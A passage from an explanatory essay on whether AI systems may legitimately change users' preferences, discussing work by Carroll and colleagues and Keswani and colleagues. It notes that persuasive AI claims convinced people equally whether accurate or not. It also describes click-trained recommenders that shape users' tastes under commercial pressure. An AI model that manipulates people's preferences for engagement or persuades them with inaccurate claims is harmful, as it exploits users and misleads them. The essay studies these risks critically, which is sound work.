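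This is the most promising criterion for opinions, but it can't rely on people's own reports. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and both were linked to people's sense of having learned a lot, so somebody would have to check the claims. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices, which would at least help to separate changes due to reflection from those due to fatigue. The criterion is less useful for tastes, because people usually come to like a food such as mushrooms by trying it a few times, not by reasoning. What matters then is whether they wanted to try it and could easily stop.

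### Helping without a complete theory

Carroll and colleagues think designers can start building before they solve all this. People can generally help one another in acceptable ways without a complete theory of how to help someone whose preferences change. Carroll and colleagues compare the problem to combining the preferences of different people, where impossibility results haven't prevented practical decisions. Designers might likewise find acceptable trade-offs without a general definition of the best one.

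This is a good reply to anyone who would wait for a perfect formula, because the right choice is often fairly clear. Designers can decide that an app should leave Bob alone without a theory of personal identity. But a friend who encourages Derek to write poetry can see that he is miserable and stop. She usually knows him well, doesn't earn money from every poem, and has only limited influence over him. A recommender trained on clicks lacks most of these safeguards. The comparison with human help is more convincing for systems whose designers check how users are doing with measures other than the reward, and let users undo changes they regret.

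Carroll and colleagues also note that even a company concerned only with its users' welfare would face these choices, and that commercial pressure often pulls real companies away from that goal.
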